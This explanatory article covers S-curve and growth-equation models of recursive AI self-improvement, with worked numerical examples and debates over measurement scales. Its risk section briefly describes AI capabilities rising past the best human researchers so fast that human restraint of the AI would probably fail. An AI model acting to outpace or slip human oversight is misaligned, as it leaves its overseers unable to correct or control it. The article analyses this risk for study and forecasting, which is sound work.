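# S-curve models of recursive self-improvement in AI

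## The S-curve model and its origins

S-curve models of recursive self-improvement give a simple account of how AI systems help build their successors. They relate the capability of the AI used in the work to the improvement that results. In these models, weak systems add almost nothing, stronger ones add a great deal, and systems near some limit again add little because the easy improvements have already been made. On a graph, the relation looks like a stretched letter S. The steep part matters most because a gain in capability there may produce an even larger one.

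The S-curve model is informal and dates from 2026, but the question behind it, whether machine intelligence could improve itself, goes back to the first years of computing.

### How AI takes part in building AI

A current AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training. First, the network predicts the next fragment of text throughout a large collection of writing and code, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Then developers give the model tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, score its attempts, and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A large training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Because these runs are so expensive, researchers first use small models to test ideas such as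 a new way of connecting the network, a different mix of data, or another scoring rule. Many ideas fail, and the rest go into the next large run.

AI now helps with most of this. According to the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that enters the company's codebase (Fortune, June 2026). AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, also do some of the experimental work, including proposing experiments, analysing results and reproducing published papers (Burtsev, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026). To prepare training data, models can filter out poor text and write new examples, which works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Ideas are harder to judge. A model can find a neglected proposal in the literature, but the worth of an original one may become clear only after expensive trials. OpenAI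 aims to build an automated AI researcher (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is feedback in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which can then contribute more. The feedback may be weak or strong, and people may do most of the work or hardly any. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, found that some people apply the term to any such feedback, while others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the term in a third sense, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Clark distinguishing that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity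 of AI laboratories speeds up and the speedup compounds.

The broad sense of recursive self-improvement suits S-curve models because the curve has to show how strong the feedback is. It also doesn't imply a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure. The loop is recursive because improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. Each system must help build a successor that is better at improving AI, so that the next advance of similar size takes less effort, or the same resources produce a bigger one. This must continue through a sequence of systems. An AI that speeds up one project without making the next one easier would not meet this test.

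### Turing's pile and Good's explosion

Alan Turing borrowed the term "super-critical" from nuclear physics to describe minds. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also used the comparison of an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

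Turing suggested that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are "super-critical", and in these a single idea may grow into a whole theory. He considered animal minds clearly sub-critical and asked, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?"

Turing's comparison is narrower than the modern use, because it describes ideas multiplying within a mind, not machines building better machines. He also didn't present it as a proof, and called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". But the same arithmetic can be applied to AI development. Suppose that every gain in AI capability leads, one round later, to a further gain half as large. A first gain of 1 unit brings 0.5, then 0.25, and the total never passes 2. If each gain instead leads to one 1.5 times as large, the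 gains are 1, 1.5, 2.25, and about 3.4, and they keep growing for as long as the ratio holds. AI development is super-critical when a gain in capability produces a larger one, and sub-critical when it produces a smaller one.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, extended the argument from ideas to machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's account to 1959, but people quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such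 machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He also expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that has held up better than the date. The missed date does not affect his argument, which concerns what happens once the machine exists. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine's ability to design a better machine does not guarantee that the improvements stay the same size. Each might be half as large as the one before, and the process would then stall a little above where it began.

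In *The Singularity* (2010), a philosophical treatment of Good's argument, Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. With that premise, the explosion looks much more plausible. Under an S-curve model, the thesis does not always hold. Returns may be proportionate or better over some range of capability, but less than proportionate below and above that range.

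### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, turned the dispute into a question about quantities. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much an AI project gets back for what it puts in. The project can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms to get cognitive labour, then use that labour to make larger, faster or better-designed minds.

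Yudkowsky also used an atomic pile, but a real one, which produced the first human-made critical reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Its key number was k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. If k is below 1, the reaction fades. In the Chicago pile k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. Yudkowsky said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent and does not look for ways around an obstacle. He wanted a simple process to help him state the question, and then set out three positions on what k might be for AI.

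If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On many computing problems, each further step of performance takes a multiple of the previous effort, so an amount of work w returns only about the logarithm of w. Reinvestment then barely helps. If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that return to the original work raises the return to only 6.915, and further rounds hardly change it. If k is just above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy, in which clever people reinvest their discoveries, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI might gradually raise that growth rate. An "intelligence explosion" needs a k far above 1. One argument for it is that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each substantial advance in cognition. Another is that an AI could use its discoveries to improve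 itself, whereas no human discovery has yet let its discoverers speed up their own neurons or enlarge their brains.

Yudkowsky leaned towards large returns, but his more useful contribution was to demand that every side, including his own, write its view as curves relating cumulative investment to output. Each side should also declare its assumptions about which curves are likely, and specify how the curves bear on the historical record so that history could rule some of them out. He wanted the range of curves that survived this test, rather than a single line through the data. Computer chess shows why the specification matters. Exponentially more computing power for a fixed program gives only linear gains in search depth and, it seems, in rating. That looks like sharply diminishing returns, but chess algorithms had meanwhile improved much faster than chess hardware, and a curve drawn for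 hardware alone would omit that improvement.

His paper already describes the two ends of an S-curve separately. He considered the possibility that an AI below some level cannot usefully improve AI at all, much as mice would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice. Human computer scientists would have to make the improvements until the AI could do computer science itself. For the later end, the paper has the fizzle argument, that researchers make the easiest improvements first and soon run out of them. Someone who accepts both ideas can let k start low, rise and then fall, instead of fixing it at one value.

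### The S-curve as Jay drew it

Hunter Jay combined these ideas in *The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement*, published on 20 March 2026 in his newsletter, *Simply Thought*. Jay, an engineer who founded Ripe Robotics and ran it until 2024, also posted the piece on the forum LessWrong as HunterJay.

The S-curve model plots the intelligence that goes into building a better AI on the horizontal axis and the intelligence that comes out on the vertical axis. AI systems at the left end of the curve are too weak to help much, and at the right end further improvements are very hard to find. In between, the process is super-critical, meaning that each unit of intelligence put in raises the resulting performance by more than one unit.

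Jay then split the single curve into a series of overlapping ones, each for a kind of work that goes into building the next AI; he named ten, from fixing bugs to original research. Fairly weak systems can help with the early kinds, while the later ones take more intelligence. He expected rapid gains if AI has reached the steep part of one curve, and very rapid gains if it has reached the steep part of many at once. This gives the model a modest predictive use. Weaker systems helped develop the AI that people can use today, so the effect of research skills that AI has only just acquired will appear in models still in training. A list of those skills is therefore some guide to the next jump. Jay's own estimate of where AI stands on the ten curves made him more confident of fast progress in the near term, but he had no strong opinion about what comes after.

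He called it "a very simple model" and a tool for thinking, and said its results aren't objective because he guessed where AI sits on each curve. The model leaves out hardware bottlenecks, which he thought might slow progress once AI has found the easier algorithmic improvements. It also does not assume that the curve flattens early, though the term "S-curve" can suggest this. He noted that the curve might flatten only after someone has turned the entire planet into computers.

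The axes have no scales, so the drawing cannot show where, or whether, the ratio of units out to units in exceeds one, as the claim of a super-critical middle requires. Jay suggested reading both axes as logarithmic, but a slope above one would then compare percentage changes, which is a different threshold. A curve can also be S-shaped but too shallow to become super-critical anywhere. The S shape follows from two fairly safe assumptions, that very weak AI cannot help and that improvements eventually run out, but the super-critical middle is a third assumption that needs its own evidence.

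The horizontal axis of Jay's graph is capability, whereas many familiar S-curves, such as the spread of telephones through a population, plot a quantity against time. Each generation of AI moves along the axis by as much as the previous one helped it to gain, so development takes small steps through the flat beginning and a few large ones through the steep middle. The middle would therefore feel faster to people living through it than it looks on the graph.

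### What the shape means for risk

How suddenly AI capabilities could rise depends on how steep the middle of the curve is and how soon development reaches it. Safety testing, legislation and changes in working life all take time. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought, warned that a very fast advance could outpace society's capacity to prepare and adapt. A long, flat beginning makes preparation harder, because years of modest help from AI would be a poor guide to what follows. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Chicago pile. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, had calculated in advance roughly which layer of uranium would take the pile past the threshold. If he had relied only on the earlier graph of neutron levels, or added bricks to see what happened, the results could have been disastrous.

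Nobody has a calculation of that kind for AI, and the pace of progress is a poor guide to whether a system is super-critical. According to Burtsev, a system can become super-critical before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can come simply from more chips and researchers, without super-critical feedback. He also ties the threshold to the whole process of research and development, so it need not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. The process may require far less than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

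How far capabilities could rise depends on headroom, the improvement still available before a limit. If the curve flattens just above the best current systems, even a steep middle section gives only a short burst of progress. If an equally steep curve flattens much higher, AI could pass well beyond the best human researchers before progress slows. Yudkowsky argued that in that case, plans that rely on people noticing a problem and restraining the AI would probably fail.

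Opinion is divided on the current state of recursive self-improvement. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and had asked for mandatory safety rules. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made a rough calculation that the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power, but they found that it appears to be strengthening. Two of them, writing for METR, examined reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, and found none strong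 enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

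## One S-curve worked through

If we put numbers on both axes of Jay's S-curve, we can follow a line of AI systems from one generation to the next. We can also see that the claim that the middle of the curve yields more than one unit out for each unit in has three possible meanings, each of which applies to a different part of the curve.

The function F(x) = 10x²/(16 + x²) is S-shaped, where x is the capability of an AI system and F(x) is the capability of the successor it builds. The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has fitted it to data, and its units are arbitrary. When x is small, the 16 makes up most of the denominator and the output is tiny, so an AI of capability 0.5 builds a successor of capability 0.15. As x grows, the curve rises steeply, then levels off just below 10 because the 16 hardly matters when x is very large.

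### Three meanings of the threshold

An AI of capability 3 builds a successor of capability 3.6. The output exceeds the input, which is the simplest meaning of "more than one unit out". The solutions of F(x) = x are 0, 2 and 8, and every AI with capability between 2 and 8 builds a successor more capable than itself.

The slope of the curve measures how much a successor's capability changes when its builder is slightly more capable. Raising the builder's capability from 3.0 to 3.1 raises the successor's by about 0.15, to about 3.75, so the slope there is about 1.5. The slope exceeds 1 for capabilities between about 0.88 and 4.83. This range is "super-critical" in the sense that follows from Turing's atomic pile, because a small disturbance grows there instead of fading.

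Elasticity is the same comparison in percentages. Raising an AI's capability from 3 to 3.1 is a 3.3 per cent increase, and it raises the successor's capability by 4.2 per cent, so the elasticity is a little under 1.3. For this curve the elasticity is 32/(16 + x²), which starts at 2 and falls steadily, dropping below 1 at a capability of 4. The ratio of the successor's capability to the AI's own rises while the elasticity is above 1, so it peaks at 4, where an AI builds a successor 25 per cent more capable than itself.

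| Capability in | Capability out | Output exceeds input? | Slope | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | no | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0.59 | no | 1.11 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.60 | yes | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| 4.5 | 5.59 | yes | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 6.92 | yes | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 8.62 | no | 0.24 | 0.28 |

All three conditions hold only between capability 2 and capability 4. At capability 1, the slope and the elasticity are both above 1, but the AI builds something worse than itself. At capability 6, it builds something better than itself, but a small head start shrinks by the next generation. Anyone who claims that AI development has become super-critical therefore has to specify which condition they mean.

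### A threshold at 2 and a ceiling at 8

Each output of the loop becomes the next input. A line of AI systems that starts at 1.8 goes 1.68, 1.51, 1.24, 0.88, 0.46, 0.13, 0.01, and is almost at zero after seven generations. A line that starts at 2.2, less than a quarter higher, goes 2.32, 2.52, 2.84, 3.36, 4.13, 5.16, 6.25, 7.09, 7.59, 7.83, and keeps rising slowly towards 8, near the ceiling.

The split occurs because the curve's slope at 2 is 1.6, so each generation multiplies a small distance above or below 2 by about 1.6. A lineage that starts 0.2 above the threshold is 0.32 above it after one generation and 0.52 above it after two. One that starts 0.2 below falls away at a similar rate. A lineage that starts at exactly 2 would stay there, but mathematicians call the point unstable because the slightest disturbance would send later generations up or down.

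At 8 the slope is only 0.4, so a nearby line gets closer to this ceiling each generation. A line 0.17 below the ceiling is 0.07 below it one generation later. A line that started above the ceiling, at 10, would fall to 8.62 and then 8.23. That makes 8 a stable point, where the line settles from above or below.

Starting from 2.2, the gain per generation grows from 0.12 to 1.09, then shrinks to 0.24 and less. The gain starts to shrink past 4.83, where the slope falls below 1, but each AI after that point is still better than its maker.

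A sceptic in an online discussion of intelligence explosions described a loop whose gains shrink from the start. Ten million copies of an AI with an IQ of 180 design a successor with an IQ of 190. Ten million copies of that successor design one with an IQ of 195, and the series approaches 200 without passing it. Each AI's IQ is half its predecessor's plus 100. The output always exceeds the input, but the slope is one half, so each gain is half the previous one. This is a numerical example of the stall that Good's argument didn't rule out. The sceptic treated the amount of research each further gain requires as an empirical question, and didn't predict this outcome.

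The lower end of the worked example is less realistic than the upper end. If an AI of capability 1.8 built a successor of capability 1.68, its developers would keep the old one. People also do part of the work, and they still contribute when the AI is weak. If human researchers add 0.5 to every successor's capability, the threshold disappears, because the curve then lies above the line where output equals input up to a new ceiling near 8.8. Any human contribution above about 0.42 removes the threshold.

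This version starts with no AI and takes ten generations to reach 1.5, but only six more to reach 6.5. In the first ten generations, people supply a large part of each successor's capability. Their steady effort brings slow progress at first, but it eventually moves the AIs onto the steep part of the curve. Someone who saw only the first ten generations would have little warning of how much faster the next six would be.

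### The same curve as a gain

The vertical axis can also stand for the improvement that results from the AI's help, with each generation stepping up by that amount. This is closer to what Jay had in mind. The next AI then has capability x + F(x), because it keeps what its predecessor had and adds the gain. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast such feedback could become, includes a model of the same form. Read this way, the curve produces a different history:

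| Generation | Capability | Gain to the next generation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.36 | 86% |
| 2 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 119% |
| 3 | 6.47 | 7.24 | 112% |
| 4 | 13.7 | 9.22 | 67% |
| 5 | 22.9 | 9.70 | 42% |

Capability no longer dies away. An AI of capability 1 now sets off rapid growth, whereas its successors got weaker when the curve gave the successor's whole capability. Capability also has no ceiling. The gain per generation levels off near 10, so late progress continues at a steady rate.

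The three conditions also change meaning. Capability more than doubles in one generation where F(x) exceeds x, between 2 and 8, but it also grows outside that range. The slope no longer determines whether a head start grows or shrinks, because the old capability carries over. At capability 1, an AI with a head start of 0.1 passes on the 0.1 and adds another 0.11. At capability 20, it adds almost nothing to the head start but still passes it on in full. Every gain is larger than the one before, even late in the table, where percentage growth is slowing.

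The informative condition is whether the elasticity of the gain is above 1, because the percentage growth rate then rises with capability. On this curve, that happens only while capability is below 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model from October 2026, bases its definition of a software intelligence explosion on this condition. Under this definition, an explosion occurs if progress in AI, with other inputs fixed, eventually raises the growth rate of the technology at a sustained proportional rate. A temporary rise is not enough, so the worked curve contains no explosion, because its growth rate falls permanently once capability passes 4.

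A measurement taken at one point on the curve could easily mislead. Researchers who measured an elasticity of 1.88 at capability 1 and assumed it would stay there would forecast growth that accelerates without end. Ord reaches the same conclusion about single measurements for a much wider class of curves. He counts a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. But the evidence is limited, since the outcome depends on the whole curve and weak returns in one range can give way to stronger ones in another. He suggests also watching how the elasticity changes.

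Neither reading of the curve matches AI development on its own. The gain reading avoids the odd result that weak systems build still weaker ones, but it leaves out the limit near which improvements are supposed to run out. With that limit included, the gain falls back to zero at some high capability, so its graph is a hump. The first reading already implies this hump, because F(x) minus x rises from zero at 2 to about 1.1 and returns to zero at 8. A curve of successors can therefore be S-shaped while the curve of gains isn't, so a graph of an S-curve needs a label on its vertical axis.

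### Changing the units

The worked example assumed that capability comes in units, but nobody has agreed on any. Suppose a new test gives every AI the square of its old score. The threshold moves from 2 to 4 and the ceiling from 8 to 64, but they still correspond to the same two AI systems. The new scores don't change whether a line of AIs dies away or climbs.

The slopes at the threshold and the ceiling also stay the same, 1.6 and 0.4. Input and output are equal at those points, so the new scoring stretches a small change in either by the same factor. Elsewhere the slope can change. An AI that scored 5 on the old test had a slope of 0.95, just sub-critical. On the new test it scores 25 and has a slope of 1.16, which makes it super-critical even though neither the AI nor what it can build has changed.

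Logarithmic axes, which Jay suggested, have a larger effect, because the slope on them is the elasticity. The elasticity of the worked curve starts at 2 and only falls, so on these axes the curve has no flat beginning and isn't an S. It is steepest at the far left, where the AI contributes almost nothing.

When the 0.5 from human researchers is included, the curve again starts out flat on logarithmic axes. Its slope is close to zero for very weak AI, rises above 1 when AI capability is between about 1 and 3.6, and then falls. A weak AI barely changes the result in percentage terms because people do nearly all the work. Jay's suggestion therefore fits a curve that includes human research better than one in which AI works alone.

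How much of an S-curve model means anything depends on the kind of scale behind it. An essay on graphs of AI progress, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, distinguishes three kinds:

- An ordinal scale only ranks things. It is enough to show that a successor is better than its maker.
- An interval scale has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. Comparing the sizes of two gains, and so measuring a slope, requires one.
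- A ratio scale also has a true zero, as the Kelvin scale of temperature does. Percentages, and so elasticities, require this. Going from 1°C to 2°C doesn't make anything twice as hot.

IQ has no true zero, since testers set the average at 100 by convention. If they had set it at 0, the AI with an IQ of 180 would score 80. The slope in the sceptic's example would still be one half, but the elasticity at that point would drop from 0.47 to 0.44. The equal spacing of IQ points is also doubtful, because traditional tests produce it by fitting people's ranks to a bell curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has an arbitrary zero too. OpenAI's GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on it and now scores 150, because Epoch changed the scale.

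### Measures that hide or create an explosion

Ord sees two problems with measuring intelligence. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is. Some people equate it with what a system can do, while the computer scientist François Chollet argues that it is how efficiently a system learns to do things. The second is that even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems, they would still have to decide how to assign numbers to them. Ord thinks far fewer people have noticed this second problem.

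In chess's Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 per cent of the points in their games. Ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. Ed Felten, writing in 2018 for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, used this to argue against Good. If designing machines is like chess, exponential improvements in the designer bring only linear improvements in its designs, and machine intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line.

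But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model, a measure Ord calls more fundamental. In that model, the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength. Chess programs have historically gained about 50 Elo points a year, which increases their strength by about a third each year. At that rate, strength grows more than five thousandfold over thirty years.

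Felten had anticipated the objection. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that the two scales make identical predictions and that anyone can turn linear growth into exponential growth by rescaling. He defended Elo as the natural scale because chess officials had chosen it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's player classes are 200 points apart on it. These are good reasons to use Elo for organising chess, but they don't show that Elo points are the right unit for an AI's ability to design its successor. Playing better chess doesn't help a program design better chess programs, so chess ratings on either scale don't measure the unknown quantity, which is how much a better designer speeds up the next design.

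Felten's point about the ceiling is stronger because it holds on both scales. Nobody can play better than perfectly. He cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500, and expected progress to level off within a few years. The essay on graphs of AI progress describes a later sign of the limit. Tournaments between programs now use unbalanced starting positions, because the weaker program would keep drawing from the normal one.

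Taking a logarithm can also hide an acceleration. Suppose a quantity's monthly growth rate rises from 10 per cent to 20, then to 30, and so on. The quantity grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm grows only as the square of time, which is slower than exponential. As Ord notes, whether growth counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend entirely on whether someone plots a measure or its logarithm.

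Other measures show an explosion where nothing dramatic has happened. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. An AI that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails, on average, once in ten tasks. At 99 per cent it fails once in a hundred, and at 100 per cent it never fails. As an AI became perfectly reliable, its mean time between failures would therefore rise to infinity, while its accuracy would only rise to 100 per cent.

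Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates. The sceptic's IQ example can also produce an infinity. If we score each AI as 1 divided by the distance between its IQ and 200, the series 180, 190, 195, 197.5 becomes 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4. The score doubles with every generation and grows without limit, even though the gains in IQ keep halving.

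METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, has some of this character. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Ord compares it to a mean time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

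The time horizon also gives strange results well short of infinity if it is treated as a direct measure of capability. The same essay compares two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 719. By this measure, the 426-minute increase exceeds all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, yet it is only about 1.3 doublings. The essay also finds that the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the Epoch index are "essentially the same picture" with a different vertical axis. A steepening graph of time horizons is therefore poor evidence that AI development has reached the steep part of an S-curve.

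Some conclusions still hold when the measure changes. Ord shows this for a mathematical singularity, in which a quantity grows past every limit within a finite time. If a quantity does that, so does its logarithm, and the same holds for any two measures where unlimited growth in one implies unlimited growth in the other. He doesn't expect real AI to reach infinity, because some limit would stop it first. The result fails for pairs like accuracy and time between failures, where only one measure has a maximum.

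The most robust conclusions about an S-curve with a ceiling require only a ranking of the AIs. A ranking is enough to determine whether successors are better than their makers, which AI marks the threshold and which the ceiling, and on which side of the threshold development starts. The steepness of the middle and how much of the curve is super-critical depend on the scale used to measure the AIs.

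A better scale would tie capability to something that matters for research, and Burtsev proposes cost. He takes a fixed set of tasks, a fixed standard of quality and fixed prices, and records how far the lowest cost of completing each task has fallen. Capability is a weighted average of the logarithms of those falls, so halving every cost adds the same amount whatever the starting costs. A slope on this scale compares percentage savings, which have a definite meaning to anyone paying for research. He describes the scale as a local one for research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence. It can't account for tasks that were impossible before, because they have no earlier cost to compare, and those tasks may matter most when AI starts doing research that people can't.

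## Growth equations that weigh feedback against rising difficulty

The S-curve in the worked example advances one generation at a time but doesn't specify how long a generation takes. Economists who study AI progress usually include time explicitly, using an equation for how fast a technology is improving at any moment. Better AI does more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates if this feedback outweighs the rising difficulty.

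Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives an early version of this balance. In its formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled design effort that people or the system itself put into improving it. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Suppose the system does all the work, so that optimization power equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential.

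### Growth that slows, holds steady or blows up

All of these outcomes fit one equation, dA/dt = kA^p. A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, measures how strongly the level feeds back into the speed.

| Growth exponent | Effect of doubling A on the speed of improvement | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
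| p = 0 | none | a straight line |
| p = 0.5 | up 41% | as the square of time |
| p = 1 | doubles | exponential |
| p = 2 | quadruples | infinite at a finite date |

The last row follows from how the doubling time changes. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is half as long when p is 2. In that case, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. The total never passes 24 months, so A exceeds every finite level before month 24. For any p above 1, A also exceeds every finite level within a limited time, though that time is longer when p is close to 1.

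Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, proved a version that doesn't require progress to follow the equation exactly. If capability always improves at least as fast as aA^p, with a constant a and some p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than A₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level. For the example with p = 2, this bound is 24 months. If capability never improves faster than aA^p, with p at most 1 and a bounded, it can't become infinite in a finite time. The mathematics is sound, but measurements of today's systems can't establish that the premise holds at every higher level of capability.

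### AI as the research workforce

The power law doesn't explain where p comes from. For that, most recent work on AI uses a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time will sometimes make the same discovery, and the second copy adds almost nothing. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent.

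The exponent β, which is above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find. AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from datasets and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same researchers achieve falls by 29 per cent each time the level of technology doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so percentage growth keeps slowing. In Jones's account, technology has still grown exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, has too.

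AI can provide researchers in another way. Suppose it can do all AI research as well as people can, and let A be algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. A fixed stock of computing power, C, therefore supplies research labour L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is now p = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

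Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this derivation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also research ways to make itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the same simplification may overstate what more labour can do. If only the total amount of labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and even a very large number of mediocre AI researchers may likewise be unable to replace an excellent one.

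### Two numbers for the same threshold

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that p is 1.1. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. But new ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.71. Together, these effects make growth 7 per cent faster, so each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 11.2 and the third 10.4. The whole series adds up to about 179 months, or 15 years.

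If β is 0.75 instead, the rising difficulty of finding ideas multiplies the growth rate by 0.59, which outweighs the effect of the larger workforce. Each doubling then takes 11 per cent longer than the last. Efficiency still rises without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling, even though AI is doing all the research.

Economists usually state the threshold in terms of the return to research, r = λ/β, instead of p. The value of r is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Since p − 1 = β(r − 1), p is above 1 exactly when r is.

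If research labour doubles once and then stays constant, efficiency grows faster at first, then growth falls back to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles before growth is back at that rate. With r at 1.2, efficiency rises 2.3-fold. If AI supplies the labour, the workforce also rises 2.3-fold, which is more than the initial doubling, so growth doesn't fall back. With r at 0.8, efficiency and the workforce rise only 1.7-fold, and growth slows.

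r is useful because researchers can estimate it from historical data. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency has doubled every year while research effort has doubled every two years, r is 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that published central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 to 4.

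However, r alone doesn't determine how fast an explosion would be. Two technologies can have the same r and different exponents:

| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 93% as long | 90 months | after 179 months |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 97% as long | 103 months | after 352 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 111% as long | 200 months | never |

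The blow-up dates in the first two rows differ by more than 14 years, but the times taken for the first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, differ by only 13 months. The 13-month difference matters more for anyone who doubts that progress can continue until a blow-up.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Jones's model with AI labour has two feedback loops. A higher level of technology makes the next ideas harder or easier to find, and it enlarges the workforce. Real AI development has more loops, some with several steps, and Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that covers them. They multiply the elasticities of all the steps in each loop, then add the results for all the loops. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the total is above 1.

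The elasticities multiply because each step turns one percentage change into another. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.3 per cent. That loop contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the direct effect of existing discoveries on new ones contributes 0.5, the total is 1.1, the same as p in the first row of the table. This total is the growth exponent at one moment, and the condition still applies if the exponent changes later.

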